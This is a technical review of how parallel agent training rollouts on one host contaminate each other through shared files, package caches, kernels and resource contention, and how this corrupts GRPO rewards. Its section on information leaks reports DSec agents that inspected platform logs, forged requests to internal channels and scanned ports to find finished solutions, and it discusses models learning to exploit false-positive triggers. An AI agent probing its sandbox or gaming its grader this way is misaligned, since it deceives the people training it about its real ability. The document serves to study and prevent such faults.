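# Cross-contamination between parallel agent training rollouts on a shared host

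## Parallel rollouts and what they share on one machine

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as fixing a bug or placing an order on a website. The model acts, a program checks the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful courses of action more likely. A rollout, also called an episode or a trajectory, is one attempt at one task, from a starting state to a reward. Training requires so many rollouts that operators run hundreds or thousands at once and place many on a single host, the physical or virtual machine that executes them.

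Cross-contamination is any effect of one rollout on another's state, observations or reward that the task's designers did not intend. One agent may overwrite a file that another is about to read, or take the network port that another's web server needs. An agent can also interfere without doing anything wrong, by using so much processor time that another agent's test exceeds its time limit. The training software receives only a reward at the end, which is not enough to tell whether the attempt was poor or was disturbed by another rollout.

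### The loop from task to reward

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs the loop for coding tasks. A task consists of a written issue, a code repository at a fixed commit, a set of tests, and an image, which is a stored filesystem with the software the project needs. The service uses the image to create a sandbox, the execution environment for one rollout. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. Edited files and running processes persist from one command to the next, so later commands depend on earlier ones.

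When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch and applies the patch in a second sandbox made from the same image. The grader, the program that inspects the result and produces the reward, runs the tests in this second sandbox. The trainer then releases both sandboxes and sends the reward to the learner, which updates the model.

Other systems grade the agent's work in the environment where it was done. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Salesforce training framework that runs hidden tests inside the container the agent has just edited. For tasks in shopping or banking applications, the grader queries the application's state after the episode ends. Because the reward comes directly from the live environment, the framework gives every rollout its own environment. If two rollouts shared one, their edits would conflict and the reward would be wrong.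 This is a design argument rather than a measurement, but it is hard to dispute where two agents write to the same database.

Both teams run eight rollouts of each task. They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the others on the same task, so a false reward in one also changes the weight given to the others. Rollouts of the same task are also the most likely to interfere with each other, because they start from the same image, tend to write to the same file names and open the same ports, and work toward the same answer.

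The scheduler determines whether sibling rollouts share a host. In a test by Yan and colleagues, default scheduling placed up to 65 of 1,000 new sandboxes on a single machine, while a setting that spreads them out placed at most three on any machine. They made this change to avoid failures in assigning network addresses, but it also changes which rollouts share a machine.

### Why operators pack rollouts together

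A sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model to generate its next action. In traces that Yan and colleagues sampled from two production campaigns, this wait took up 74–91% of the sandbox's lifetime. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that about 90% of sandboxes on DeepSeek's training and evaluation platform used, on average, no more than 5% of the CPU they had requested. Reserving the full request for each sandbox would leave most of the processors idle. DeepSeek therefore overcommits, promising more CPU in total than the machine has because it expects few sandboxes to need it at the same moment.

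DeepSeek has observed stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one node (both explained below), and doesn't treat these figures as hard limits. In a one-day sample, a production node peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. These are all counts of sandboxes. The number of rollouts on a node can be well below that, because DeepSeek's newer design splits a rollout between an agent sandbox and a separate worker container, and Amazon's grading uses a second sandbox.

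CPU demand also comes in bursts that averages don't show. A DSec sandbox goes through a setup phase, a long phase of intermittent commands, and a test phase in which CPU demand can rise again. Rollouts that start together also set up together, and some will reach their tests at the same time. They then compete for the CPU during the step that determines the reward.

Memory is harder to overcommit than CPU, because a waiting sandbox keeps its files and programs loaded. The median DSec container lasts 17.4 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for agents that operate a desktop, a batch of 256 rollouts needs 1 TB of memory at 4 GB per sandbox. It reduces this with copy-on-write, in which sandboxes share one copy of data until one of them writes to it, and that sandbox then gets a private copy of the part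 it changed. One desktop environment and 16 copies of it took 10.0 GB this way, against 17.8 GB when each copy held its own memory. In a related approach, DeepSeek's microVMs read common system files through a single copy in the host's memory.

Much of what neighbouring rollouts share is thus deliberate. This sharing does not by itself carry one rollout's changes to another, but it does make the rollouts depend on the same memory and storage.

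Amazon chose lower density. Sandman reserves the full CPU and memory for every sandbox. Each sandbox gets 2 virtual CPUs and 8 GiB, so one type of 96-CPU machine has enough memory for only 21, although it has enough processors for 46. The sandboxes on the two platforms differ in size, so 21 and 3,200 are not directly comparable, but they do show that the number of neighbours depends on policy as well as hardware.

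### Namespaces, control groups, containers and microVMs

In the simplest sandbox, each rollout gets its own directory and runs as an ordinary process on the host. Nothing confines the agent to that directory, so it can leave with one command. All rollouts also share the temporary directory, the home directory, the ports and the list of running processes.

Namespaces are one of two Linux mechanisms for separating rollouts more firmly. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global system resource so that the processes inside it appear to have their own isolated instance. Only processes in the same namespace can see changes to that instance. For example, if two rollouts in one network namespace each start a web server on port 8080, the second server normally fails to start because the port is taken. In separate network namespaces, both servers start because each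 namespace has its own port 8080. Other types of namespace isolate process numbers, the tree of mounted files, and the channels programs use to exchange messages.

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's own documentation, describes a control group, or cgroup, as a mechanism for organizing processes hierarchically. The kernel can then limit and count the CPU time, memory and other resources that each group uses. A cgroup can stop one rollout from exhausting the machine's memory, which a namespace can't do, but hiding other rollouts' files still takes a namespace. Because a limit doesn't reserve resources, rollouts that stay within their limits can still slow one another down if those limits add up to more than the host has.

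A container combines the two. It is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network, usually under cgroup limits. It still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages hardware and handles every program's requests. How much protection a container gives depends on its settings. Amazon's containers run model-written commands as the root user, with no filter on the requests those commands may make to the kernel, and Yan and colleagues explicitly claim no protection against a malicious neighbour.

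A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. Firecracker, which DSec uses to run microVMs, gives each sandbox virtual processors, virtual disks and a guest kernel, so an agent that crashes its kernel normally stops only its own sandbox. A microVM isolates a sandbox more strongly than a container does, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so a kernel failure in one of those machines should stop only the containers in it and leave the rest of the node running. A failure domain is the set of rollouts that a single fault can stop or corrupt.

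The table sets out what each kind of sandbox keeps private under ordinary settings.

| Resource | Plain directory | Container | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Own folder by convention only; temporary, home and system directories shared | Own file tree and writable layer; read-only image layers and any mounted host folder shared | Own virtual disk; read-only base images and any attached host storage shared |
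| Package cache | Usually shared through the home directory | Private inside the writable layer; shared if the operator mounts one cache into several containers | Private on the virtual disk; shared if the operator attaches a common cache |
| Ports | Shared | Own set in its own network namespace | Own set in its own network stack |
| Processes | Shared list; an agent can stop a neighbour's process if both run as the same user | Own list; the host still sees all of them | Own list under its own kernel |
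| Kernel | Shared | Shared | Own guest kernel; the host kernel underneath is shared |
| CPU | Shared, with no limit by default | Use can be capped; physical cores and processor caches shared | Own virtual CPUs; physical cores and processor caches shared |
| Memory | Shared pool, with no limit by default | Total can be capped; physical memory and its bandwidth shared | Own guest memory up to a set size; physical memory and its bandwidth shared |
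| Disk | Space and bandwidth shared | Private files, but space and bandwidth shared unless limited | Virtual disk of a set size; physical device and its bandwidth shared |
| GPU | Every GPU on the host within reach | Only the GPUs that the operator exposes; shared if several containers receive the same one | None unless the operator attaches one; physical card shared if divided |
| Outside services | Shared | Shared unless network rules block them | Shared unless network rules block them |

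A container's default isolation is easy to undo. A container started on the host's own network shares the host's ports, and a folder mounted into every sandbox is shared by all of them, regardless of other isolation. Separate network addresses alone do not stop sandboxes from contacting each other. In an early deployment of Sandman, each sandbox ran a small server that accepted commands from the trainer without checking who had sent them, and a live check by Yan and colleagues confirmed that an unrelated sandbox could run commands through it. Commands sent this way to a sandbox during grading could have changed its files and its reward.

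The microVMs in the right-hand column still share the host's physical cores, memory bandwidth and disks, and a guest kernel does not increase their capacity. The bottom row matters more for correctness. If two microVMs log in to the same test account, write to the same remote database or install from the same package mirror (a local copy of a public software repository), they can affect each other as easily as two rollouts in plain directories could. Resetting the sandbox does not help because restoring a local snapshot cannot undo effects outside it, as Huang and colleagues point out in the BunshinRL work. A failed service can also disrupt many rollouts at once. DeepSeek runs several copies of its package mirrors and gateways because an outage can make agents fail their tasks and so corrupt the reward.

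### Three routes from one rollout to another

A state leak happens through something writable that two rollouts can both reach, such as a file, a process or a service. Suppose rollout A upgrades a library in a package directory that rollout B also uses. B's tests passed before the upgrade but now fail when they load the library.

Damage to a shared kernel also counts as cross-contamination, because the kernel holds state that every container on it depends on. In production at DeepSeek, an agent searched all files from the root directory down, read a special file that exposes kernel data, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Huang and colleagues list this among ordinary commands and mistakes, with no deliberate attempt at harm.

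Resource contention can make one rollout affect another even when they share no data. For example, if rollout A compiles a large project on every CPU core it can get, rollout B's correct solution might take 70 seconds instead of 40, and the grader would stop it at 60.

The times in that example are invented, but DeepSeek has measured the effect on a test cluster. When background work took up half of a node's capacity, each step of a chess-playing application took 45.2% longer than when it ran alone. Scheduling rules that favour the chess program reduced the increase to 17.3%, and the remainder came mainly from lower processor speeds under load and competition for cache and memory bandwidth. If a game-playing agent has a fixed time limit per move, a delay of that size could make it forfeit even though it chose a legal move. The experiment measured the delay but not its effect on rewards.

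In an information leak, one rollout learns what another found or wrote. For example, rollout A might save a working patch in a temporary folder that rollout B can list. B could then copy the patch and earn the full reward without solving the task.

Unlike the other routes, this one can raise a reward, and training then reinforces the behaviour that found the leak. Agents on DSec searched their surroundings for answers by inspecting the platform's log files, sending forged requests to its internal communication channels, and scanning ports for mirrors that might hold a finished implementation. DeepSeek's cases are not evidence of a transfer between rollouts, because they concern material that the platform or the internet had made available. But an agent that searches this way would also find another rollout's patch if one were within reach.

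One event can affect other rollouts on the host in more than one way. A DSec agent ran a command that prints the same line endlessly, and the platform, which records output so that users can fetch it later, stored tens of gigabytes of it. If the disk were nearly full, the other rollouts would first have to compete for space. Once their writes began to fail, their files would also be incomplete.

### Neighbours and predecessors

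A rollout can also disturb one that starts after it finishes, if the operator reuses the sandbox and the reset leaves something behind. Reuse is common because creating an environment takes time. Luo and colleagues keep a pool of ready environments for tasks that share a configuration, and reset and reuse each one after its release. For short tasks such as running a single script, DeepSeek uses containers created in advance, and Huang and colleagues describe the cleanup between tasks as best-effort.

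Cross-contamination includes both interference between concurrent rollouts and residue from earlier ones, and the remedy for one does little for the other. Running rollouts one at a time would end the interference but leave the residue. A fresh sandbox for every rollout removes the residue inside it, but not what an earlier rollout left in a shared package cache or an outside service, and it does not protect against interference from concurrent rollouts. Interference depends on timing and may vanish when someone repeats the rollout alone, whereas residue depends on order and should return whenever the same earlier rollout runs first.

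Yan and colleagues at Amazon tested the effect of residue by running 787 gradings in reused sandboxes on 86 task instances, mixing real patches with planted traces that imitated what an earlier grading might leave. With a plain reset between uses, 64 gradings were wrong, including all 60 that followed a deliberate poisoning of the sandbox. No gradings were wrong when the service instead compared the sandbox with a record of its original state and restored or discarded it if the two differed. The test shows that a reset can look complete and still pass a false result to the next rollout, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the team planted the residue.

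## How interference changes rewards and training updates

Training relies on rewards that reflect what the agent did. Interference can make a reward misleading by changing what the agent sees, altering the state it leaves behind, or disrupting the grading. It can also prevent any result from arriving.

### From a disturbed sandbox to a wrong reward

A disturbance can change an observation, which is the output the agent reads after a command. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected an out-of-memory error into an agent's environment, and the error message appeared as ordinary command output. The agent took it for a memory problem in the task, changed its next action, and did not expose the real bug. A neighbouring rollout that uses up the host's memory could cause the same message. The grader may then correctly fail the final patch, but the training update still discourages actions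 that made sense given what the agent saw.

A disturbance can also leave the wrong final state. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a fault interrupts a command, the software running it may be unable to determine whether the command did nothing, finished, or stopped halfway. Repeating a command that lists files is harmless, but repeating one that places an order in a shopping application can create a second order, and a grader that queries the shop's database may then fail the agent.

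Grading can go wrong even when the agent's work is correct. The tests may exceed their time limit because another rollout is using the processors, or files left by an earlier rollout may affect the results. Yan and colleagues caused wrong grades in the second way by planting such files. Running the tests in a second sandbox removes most of what the agent itself left behind, but other rollouts on the host can still interfere with the tests.

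Sometimes a rollout returns no result because the host crashed or the sandbox never started. The trainer can most simply record zero, but that is also the reward for a wrong answer. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) explains that, with a pass-or-fail reward, agents trained in simulated applications can't distinguish a server crash from a failure of their own. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes the same problem in training an industrial coding model. The test harness sometimes failed before evaluating the model's code, because of missing inputs or mismatched tools, and the model was learning from those failures as if it had caused them.

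Missing results can distort measurements as well as updates. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw a validation score fall from 0.556 to 0.150 in a run where only 60 of 172 rollouts reached the grader. They traced the drop to task setup, not a worse model.

In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other agents, one agent trained a model on 72 rollouts, 26 of which were cancelled trials labelled with zero reward. The model solved 9 software tasks after training, down from 33 before. The false zeros are one possible cause of the drop, and another is that the agent left tool output out of the training data. A trainer can exclude episodes that failed because of infrastructure, or run them again, but only if it can distinguish those failures from ones caused by the agent being trained.

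### What one wrong reward does to its group

Group relative policy optimization turns rewards into updates through the group-relative advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are over all rollouts of the same task. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

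Suppose eight rollouts attempt a task and four succeed. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If a neighbouring rollout slows down the tests of one successful rollout and the grader gives it 0, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. The advantages of the three remaining successes rise to about +1.29, and those of the four real failures rise to about −0.77. The mis-scored rollout also gets −0.77 instead of +1, so the update pushes the model away from a correct solution.

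All eight advantages have changed, although the fault occurred in only one rollout. The size of the errors depends on how many of the other rollouts succeeded. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). The table gives the results for five cases, with the correct advantage before each arrow and the recorded one after it.

| True successes out of 8 | Grading error | Mis-scored rollout | Other successes | Other failures |
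|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One success scored 0 | +1 → −0.77 | +1 → +1.29 | −1 → −0.77 |
| 8 | One success scored 0 | 0 → −2.65 | 0 → +0.38 | None |
| 1 | One success scored 0 | +2.65 → 0 | None | −0.38 → 0 |
| 4 | One failure scored 1 | −1 → +0.77 | +1 → +0.77 | −1 → −1.29 |
| 0 | One failure scored 1 | 0 → +2.65 | None | 0 → −0.38 |

The largest erroneous updates occur in groups that should have produced no update. When all eight rollouts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If interference wrongly changes one of those rewards to zero, that correct solution receives an advantage of −2.65. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands training run, the share of groups with eight equal rewards rose from 44.7% in the first pass over the tasks to 51.4% in the last, because the model solved more tasks in all eight rollouts. This error can therefore affect more groups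 as a model improves.

The size of the effect depends on the algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Under it, the false zero among eight successes would get an advantage of −0.875 instead of −2.65. The survey also describes DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal. A false zero in an all-correct group would make the rewards unequal, so DAPO would keep the group and use it in the update.

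A single error hardly matters in a large run if errors favour no particular behaviour, because such errors cancel as the number of samples grows. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which reports experiments with a small model on school mathematics, calculates that one flipped verdict in a group of eight moves the group's contribution by about 1/8 of a reward unit. The run then averages that over 32 groups per step and 80 steps. This averaging does not remove the effect of errors that always fall on the same behaviour.

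A false reward also does more damage when several agents share it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains a lead agent and up to eight specialists as one organisation, and applies a single collective advantage to every token they write. One wrong reward therefore gives the wrong training signal to as many as nine agents, on episodes that can last more than five hours.

### Keeping a task group on one host or spreading it

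Because advantages depend on the group, the effect of a host fault depends on where the scheduler placed the group's members. Suppose there are eight tasks with eight rollouts each, and half of each task's rollouts truly succeed. One host then fails, and the trainer records a reward of zero for the eight rollouts on it.

If those eight rollouts are one task's whole group, their rewards are all equal and every advantage in the group is zero. That group's computation is wasted, but the other seven groups are unaffected and the model learns nothing false. If the eight rollouts belong to eight different tasks, each group receives one forced zero. The zero is still the right label if the rollout would have failed anyway, but if it would have succeeded, the group's advantages change as in the worked example above. In the worst case, every group gets one wrong label and all 64 advantages change.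 On average, about four groups would be affected.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) provides related evidence from models trained on short Python problems with deliberately reversed test results. The reversals applied either to a task's whole group of rollouts or to single rollouts. Reversing a whole group's results flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1−2p) times the correct one, so it still has the correct sign if p is below one half. Zeroing a whole group's rewards with probability p is milder because the advantages become zero instead of changing sign, and the expected advantage is (1−p) times the correct one.

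At an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B reached a best validation reward of 0.891 with whole-group errors and 0.864 with single-rollout errors, compared with 0.900 without errors. GLM4 9B reached 0.900, 0.866 and 0.905 respectively. Single-rollout errors lowered the reward more in both models, but those settings had only two training runs for Qwen and one for GLM. Plesner and colleagues reversed results in both directions and did not move sandboxes between hosts, so their experiment applies to sandbox placement only by analogy.

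Existing schedulers choose placement for other reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends repeated attempts at a task to the same preferred clusters so that they can reuse image data already stored there. A cluster contains many hosts, so this does not put a group on one machine. A group of eight cannot stay on one machine under Amazon's spreading rule, which put at most three new sandboxes on each machine in the test. A host failure there affects fewer rollouts, but it can damage only part of a group, never all of it.

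Keeping siblings on one host puts together the rollouts most likely to interfere with each other, and it helps only when a fault affects all of them equally. On a slow host, quick solutions still pass while slow ones time out, so the differences in reward reflect speed instead of correctness. Using one host per group therefore makes sense when outright machine failure is a greater risk than contention or leaks, and siblings cannot reach each other's files.

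### Random errors and errors tied to behaviour

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reward error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the model's output is correct. A systematic error depends on the specific task and output, so the model may learn to trigger or avoid it.

Random reward errors don't change the direction of learning unless they are too frequent. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong answer receives a reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a correct answer receives none. The expected reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one. The gap between them, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, scales the learning signal. A host fault that zeroes the rewards of 10% of rollouts at random gives ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, so J is 0.9. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model keeps moving toward correct solutions while J is above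 zero, drifts when it is zero, and learns the wrong behaviour when it is negative.

Experiments partly support this. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on arithmetic with false positives or false negatives at rates of 20% and 50%. Moderate random error delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards randomly flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training stops after a fixed budget.

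*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues against modelling grader errors as random, since practical graders usually follow fixed rules. The same objection applies to interference, because a fault that occurs at random may still affect some behaviours more often than others.

Faults that occur regardless of what the agent is doing can still penalise agents that take more steps. When Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.5%, about 9% of trajectories were affected, because each trajectory has many steps. If every step carries an independent 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one fault is about 9% for a rollout of 19 steps, 21% for 47 steps and 34% for 83 steps. The last two lengths are roughly the averages that Du and colleagues recorded at the start and end of their OpenHands run.

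Longer rollouts are often more careful. In the same run, the share of agents that reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. If false zeros fall mostly on long rollouts, training discourages this checking along with real waste. Contention could have a similar effect on agents that run a full test suite or compile a large project, because they are the first to exceed their time limit on a busy host. The error rate can also change during training. In *Singularity-Bench*, the untrained model had no timeouts under a 600-second limit, while most trained models had between 4 and 22. Those timeouts came from longer episodes, not from other rollouts on the host, but they show how training can bring a model close enough to the time limit for a slow host to matter.

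Models learn to avoid whatever earns a false zero, meaning a zero reward for correct work. Egashira and colleagues gave zero to correct answers written in a common mathematical notation, and the model stopped using the notation and then learned normally. When they rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Giving up a notation is harmless, but a coding agent that avoids running tests becomes worse at its job. No one has yet shown that contention causes this kind of avoidance. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of reward errors in agentic tasks, and nearly all the training experiments they reviewed used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics.

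### When a neighbour's file makes a test pass

Interference can also create a false positive, a reward for work that does not deserve one. Suppose rollout A repairs a library in a package directory that rollout B also uses. B's patch does nothing, but its tests load the repaired library and pass. If the other seven rollouts in B's group fail, B gets an advantage of +2.65, and the update makes the other seven slightly less likely, including any that came close to a real solution.

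False positives appear to lower scores more than false negatives do. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the clean score was 20.8. It fell to 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and to 14.6 when most were false positives, with J at 0.3 in both conditions.

The larger danger is a false positive that the model can cause again. Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word, correct or not. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it and still did the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in clean training. Accuracy could collapse even when false positives were very rare at first, so their rate before training didn't predict the outcome.

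The effect on training therefore depends on whether B's actions caused the reward. If A's library happened to be on B's path, they did not, and the error behaves much like noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparable case in which incomplete tests accepted wrong programs, but the model did not learn to exploit the tests. Training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. If B instead searched for A's patch and copied it, the search earned the reward, and the model can repeat it in every later task.

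Such a leak works only when another rollout has already found a solution. This offers some protection, since in the arithmetic experiments the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The protection may not last in a shared sandbox, because searches would find usable files more often as more agents succeed and leave them behind. The leak could then become worth exploiting halfway through a run that had looked safe.

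### How often sandbox faults reach training

The best available figures come from the KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) on training a coding agent. The team first blamed its training algorithm for slow progress and frequent collapses, and spent considerable effort tuning it. It then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. In the worst cases, a single misalignment at the sandbox boundary left the next 40 or so observations empty and corrupted the reward for the whole trajectory.

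Neighbours did not cause all of these sandbox faults, but one group did come from sharing machines. Many sandboxes downloaded large images at the same time, peak disk use reached about 95%, and the machines deleted old data almost continuously to make room. The resulting slowdown caused timeouts that invalidated 6–7% of all rollouts. After the team began removing unneeded images earlier, disk use fell to about 60% and these timeouts fell to below 1%.

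A second fault reversed the reward on about 6–7% of samples. Variables set while a sandbox started could override the system's configuration, so some graders read the wrong values. This would have happened even with no other rollouts on the host. A fix brought the share of reversed rewards below 1%.

The 16% is not a rate of wrong rewards, because an agent can recover from a failed command and still finish the task. The report gives no sample size or breakdown by cause. After the repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. That is strong circumstantial evidence that sandbox faults had caused many of the collapses, but the project was also changing in other ways. KAT-Coder-V2.5 also uses a different algorithm, PPO, in which a second network called a critic estimates the expected reward. A false reward in PPO gives the critic a false target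 but does not directly change the advantages of sibling rollouts. The figures therefore show how often sandboxes fail, but not what the same failures would do under a group-relative method.

Failure rates also depend on the agent program, so a rate measured with one may not hold for another. Du and colleagues trained one model with three agent programs on the same sandbox system and excluded rollouts that ended in infrastructure failure. These made up 2.4% of rollouts with OpenHands, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code. The main cause was timeouts with Claude Code and setup failures with OpenCode.

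Training curves do not reliably reveal faults of this kind. Zhou and colleagues could see the effect of their injected faults on validation curves, but Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, mostly could not. They altered observations, actions, rewards and episode endings in four simulated control tasks. With up to 10% of the values wrong, a threshold on the learning curve detected at most one faulty run in ten. Most of these faults did little harm. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both of their checks on the curve, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. But those tasks gave rewards throughout each episode, and Gou and Lu caution that the result may not hold for sparse rewards and long episodes, which are normal for coding agents.

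## Keeping files and package caches separate

Operators can rarely tell from training curves that two rollouts use the same file, so they have to find the shared paths in their sandbox configuration. Most of these paths exist by default or because someone wanted faster installs.

### Where shared files come from

The simplest case is a shared working directory. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to edit Microsoft Excel workbooks, and every agent works on a file called data.xlsx. If several rollouts ran in one directory, they would all save to that file. Suppose rollout A saves a correct workbook and rollout B saves a wrong one two seconds later. The grader then opens B's workbook for both and fails A. If they had saved in the opposite order, B would have earned a reward for A's work. Chi and colleagues present this as a hazard their design avoids, not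 one they observed, but it follows directly from two programs writing to the same path.

The temporary directory, /tmp, is easier to overlook because agents rarely write there directly, but the test suites, compilers and installers they run often do. Parallel rollouts of one task run the same test suite, so if a test writes to a fixed path such as /tmp/output.json, one rollout can read another's output. Setting the TMPDIR environment variable to a private directory redirects many programs, but not those with /tmp hardcoded. Mounting a private directory over /tmp in each sandbox works for both kinds of program.

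A home directory holds settings as well as files. If an agent edits its home configuration to point the package installer at a different download server, every other rollout using that home will also get its packages from that server. Giving each rollout its own home separates most of this state, but not always all of it. On Linux, the Python package manager uv keeps its cache under the directory named in XDG_CACHE_HOME and uses the home directory only if that variable is empty, according to its documentation, Astral's *Caching*. If an image sets the variable to a shared path, rollouts will share the cache even when each has its own home.

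Containers keep these directories private unless an operator mounts the same writable host directory into several containers. Operators usually do this to supply something large, such as a dataset, installed packages or a download cache.

A shared tree of installed packages is especially risky because agents routinely install packages. uv locks an environment during an install, which prevents simultaneous installs from corrupting it. But if two rollouts install different versions of a library, both then use whichever version was installed last. Two packages with different names can also contain modules with the same name, and Astral warns that installing them together often corrupts files. In a shared tree, this can happen even if each agent installs only one of them.

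### How package caches work

A package cache keeps what an installer has downloaded or built so that the next install can skip that work. uv stores wheels (ready-to-install Python packages), including those it has built from source. Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, keeps each package in a directory named after the package and its version, according to Bun's *Global cache*. If two rollouts share that cache and ask for the same version of a package, they look in the same directory, even if one of them has edited a file inside, because the edit does not change the directory's name.

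The main question for contamination is how files get from the cache into a project. uv offers four methods.

| Method | What the project receives | Who sees an edit that A makes in place |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | A separate file | Only A |
| Clone | A file that shares disk blocks with the cached one until someone writes to either | Only A |
| Hard link | A second name for the cached file | A, the cache and every project linked to it |
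| Symbolic link | A pointer to the cached file's path | A, the cache and every project that points to it |

Hard links are possible because Linux stores a file's content separately from its names. None of the names is the original, and the content stays on disk until the last name is deleted.

Clones are as fast as links without this sharing, and Astral lists them as uv's default on Linux and macOS. An older copy of the documentation, hosted at git.joshthomas.dev, gives hard links as the Linux default, and the release notes in *pypi uv 0.10.5* (2026) record the change to clones. According to those notes, uv falls back to hard links if cloning fails, and then to copying. XFS and Btrfs can support cloning but ext4 does not, so uv can still produce hard links on an ext4 host.

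Python's standard installer, pip, unpacks a wheel into each environment, so projects receive separate files even when they share a cache. The JavaScript package manager pnpm clones or links files from one store, much as uv does. According to *Install modes*, Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, has programs read packages directly from a global store by default, so an edit to the store reaches every project that uses the package. Go's tools mark downloaded source files as read-only, which prevents accidental edits by ordinary users, but an agent running as root can ignore file permissions.

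Build caches hold compiled output instead of downloads. A compiler cache such as ccache computes a key from the source code, the compiler and its options, and returns the stored result when the same key recurs. Dune, a build system for OCaml, has a *cache-storage-mode* setting that controls whether its cache stores entries as hard links or copies. Hard links work only when the cache and the build are on the same disk partition.

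Linux also does not allow hard links between two mounts, even when both lead to the same filesystem. If an operator mounts only the cache into a container and the project is in the container's own files, uv cannot hard-link between them and normally copies instead. The risk arises when the cache and the projects are under one mount, as with plain directories on the host or a single host folder that contains both. Astral recommends keeping the cache and projects on the same filesystem for the best performance, which is sensible on a developer's machine but can make a leak possible on a training host.

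### How an edited library reaches another rollout

Suppose two rollouts on an ext4 host share one folder that contains uv's cache and both of their environments.

1. Rollout A installs version 2.1 of a library that parses dates. uv unpacks it in the cache, fails to clone it, and creates a hard link in A's environment. The file dates.py now has two names.
2. Rollout B installs the same version. uv finds it in the cache and adds a third name.
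3. A's program crashes on an empty date. Instead of fixing the program, the agent edits dates.py in its own environment so that an empty date returns today's date. Its editing tool opens the existing file and writes to it.
4. B runs its tests. Python imports dates.py and runs A's edit. One of B's tests expects an empty date to cause an error, so the test fails, although B's work is correct.
5. A finishes, and the operator deletes its directory. This removes only one of the three names. An hour later, rollout C installs version 2.1 from the cache and receives the edited file too.

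B is unlikely to notice, since the library's version number is still 2.1. Python's compiled copy of the file does not normally protect B either. By default, uv does not compile files when it installs them, so Python compiles the file on first import and again whenever its modification time changes. Reinstalling the library may bring back the same edited file, because uv can take it from the cache. For this kind of problem, Astral advises clearing the package from the cache before reinstalling it.

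Whether the edit leaks also depends on how the agent's tool saves files. Many editors write a new file and then rename it over the old one, which would give A a separate file and leave B's unchanged. The same edit can therefore contaminate other rollouts under one agent program but not another. This example is inferred from documented behaviour, not drawn from an incident in a training run.

Setting uv's link mode to copy breaks the chain at step 1, because every environment gets its own copy of each file. Clone mode is less certain because uv may fall back to hard links. Giving each rollout its own cache through UV_CACHE_DIR breaks the chain at step 2. A's cache and environment may still share files, but an edit to those files affects only A. uv's no-cache option creates a temporary cache for a single command and then discards it.

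Bun and Dune have similar settings. Bun can use a separate cache directory for each rollout, or skip the global cache and unpack packages inside the project. Dune can store copies instead of hard links.

The copy setting prevents accidental edits from spreading, but an agent that can write to the cache can still change it directly. Preventing this requires removing write access or giving each rollout a private cache.

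### Deleted caches and wrong builds

An agent may delete a cache because the disk is nearly full or an install keeps failing. uv's cleaning command waits up to five minutes by default for other uv processes to finish. On a host where some rollout is always installing something, the command could wait the full five minutes and then fail, leaving the agent less time for its task. A force option skips the wait, but also removes the protection it gives other uv processes.

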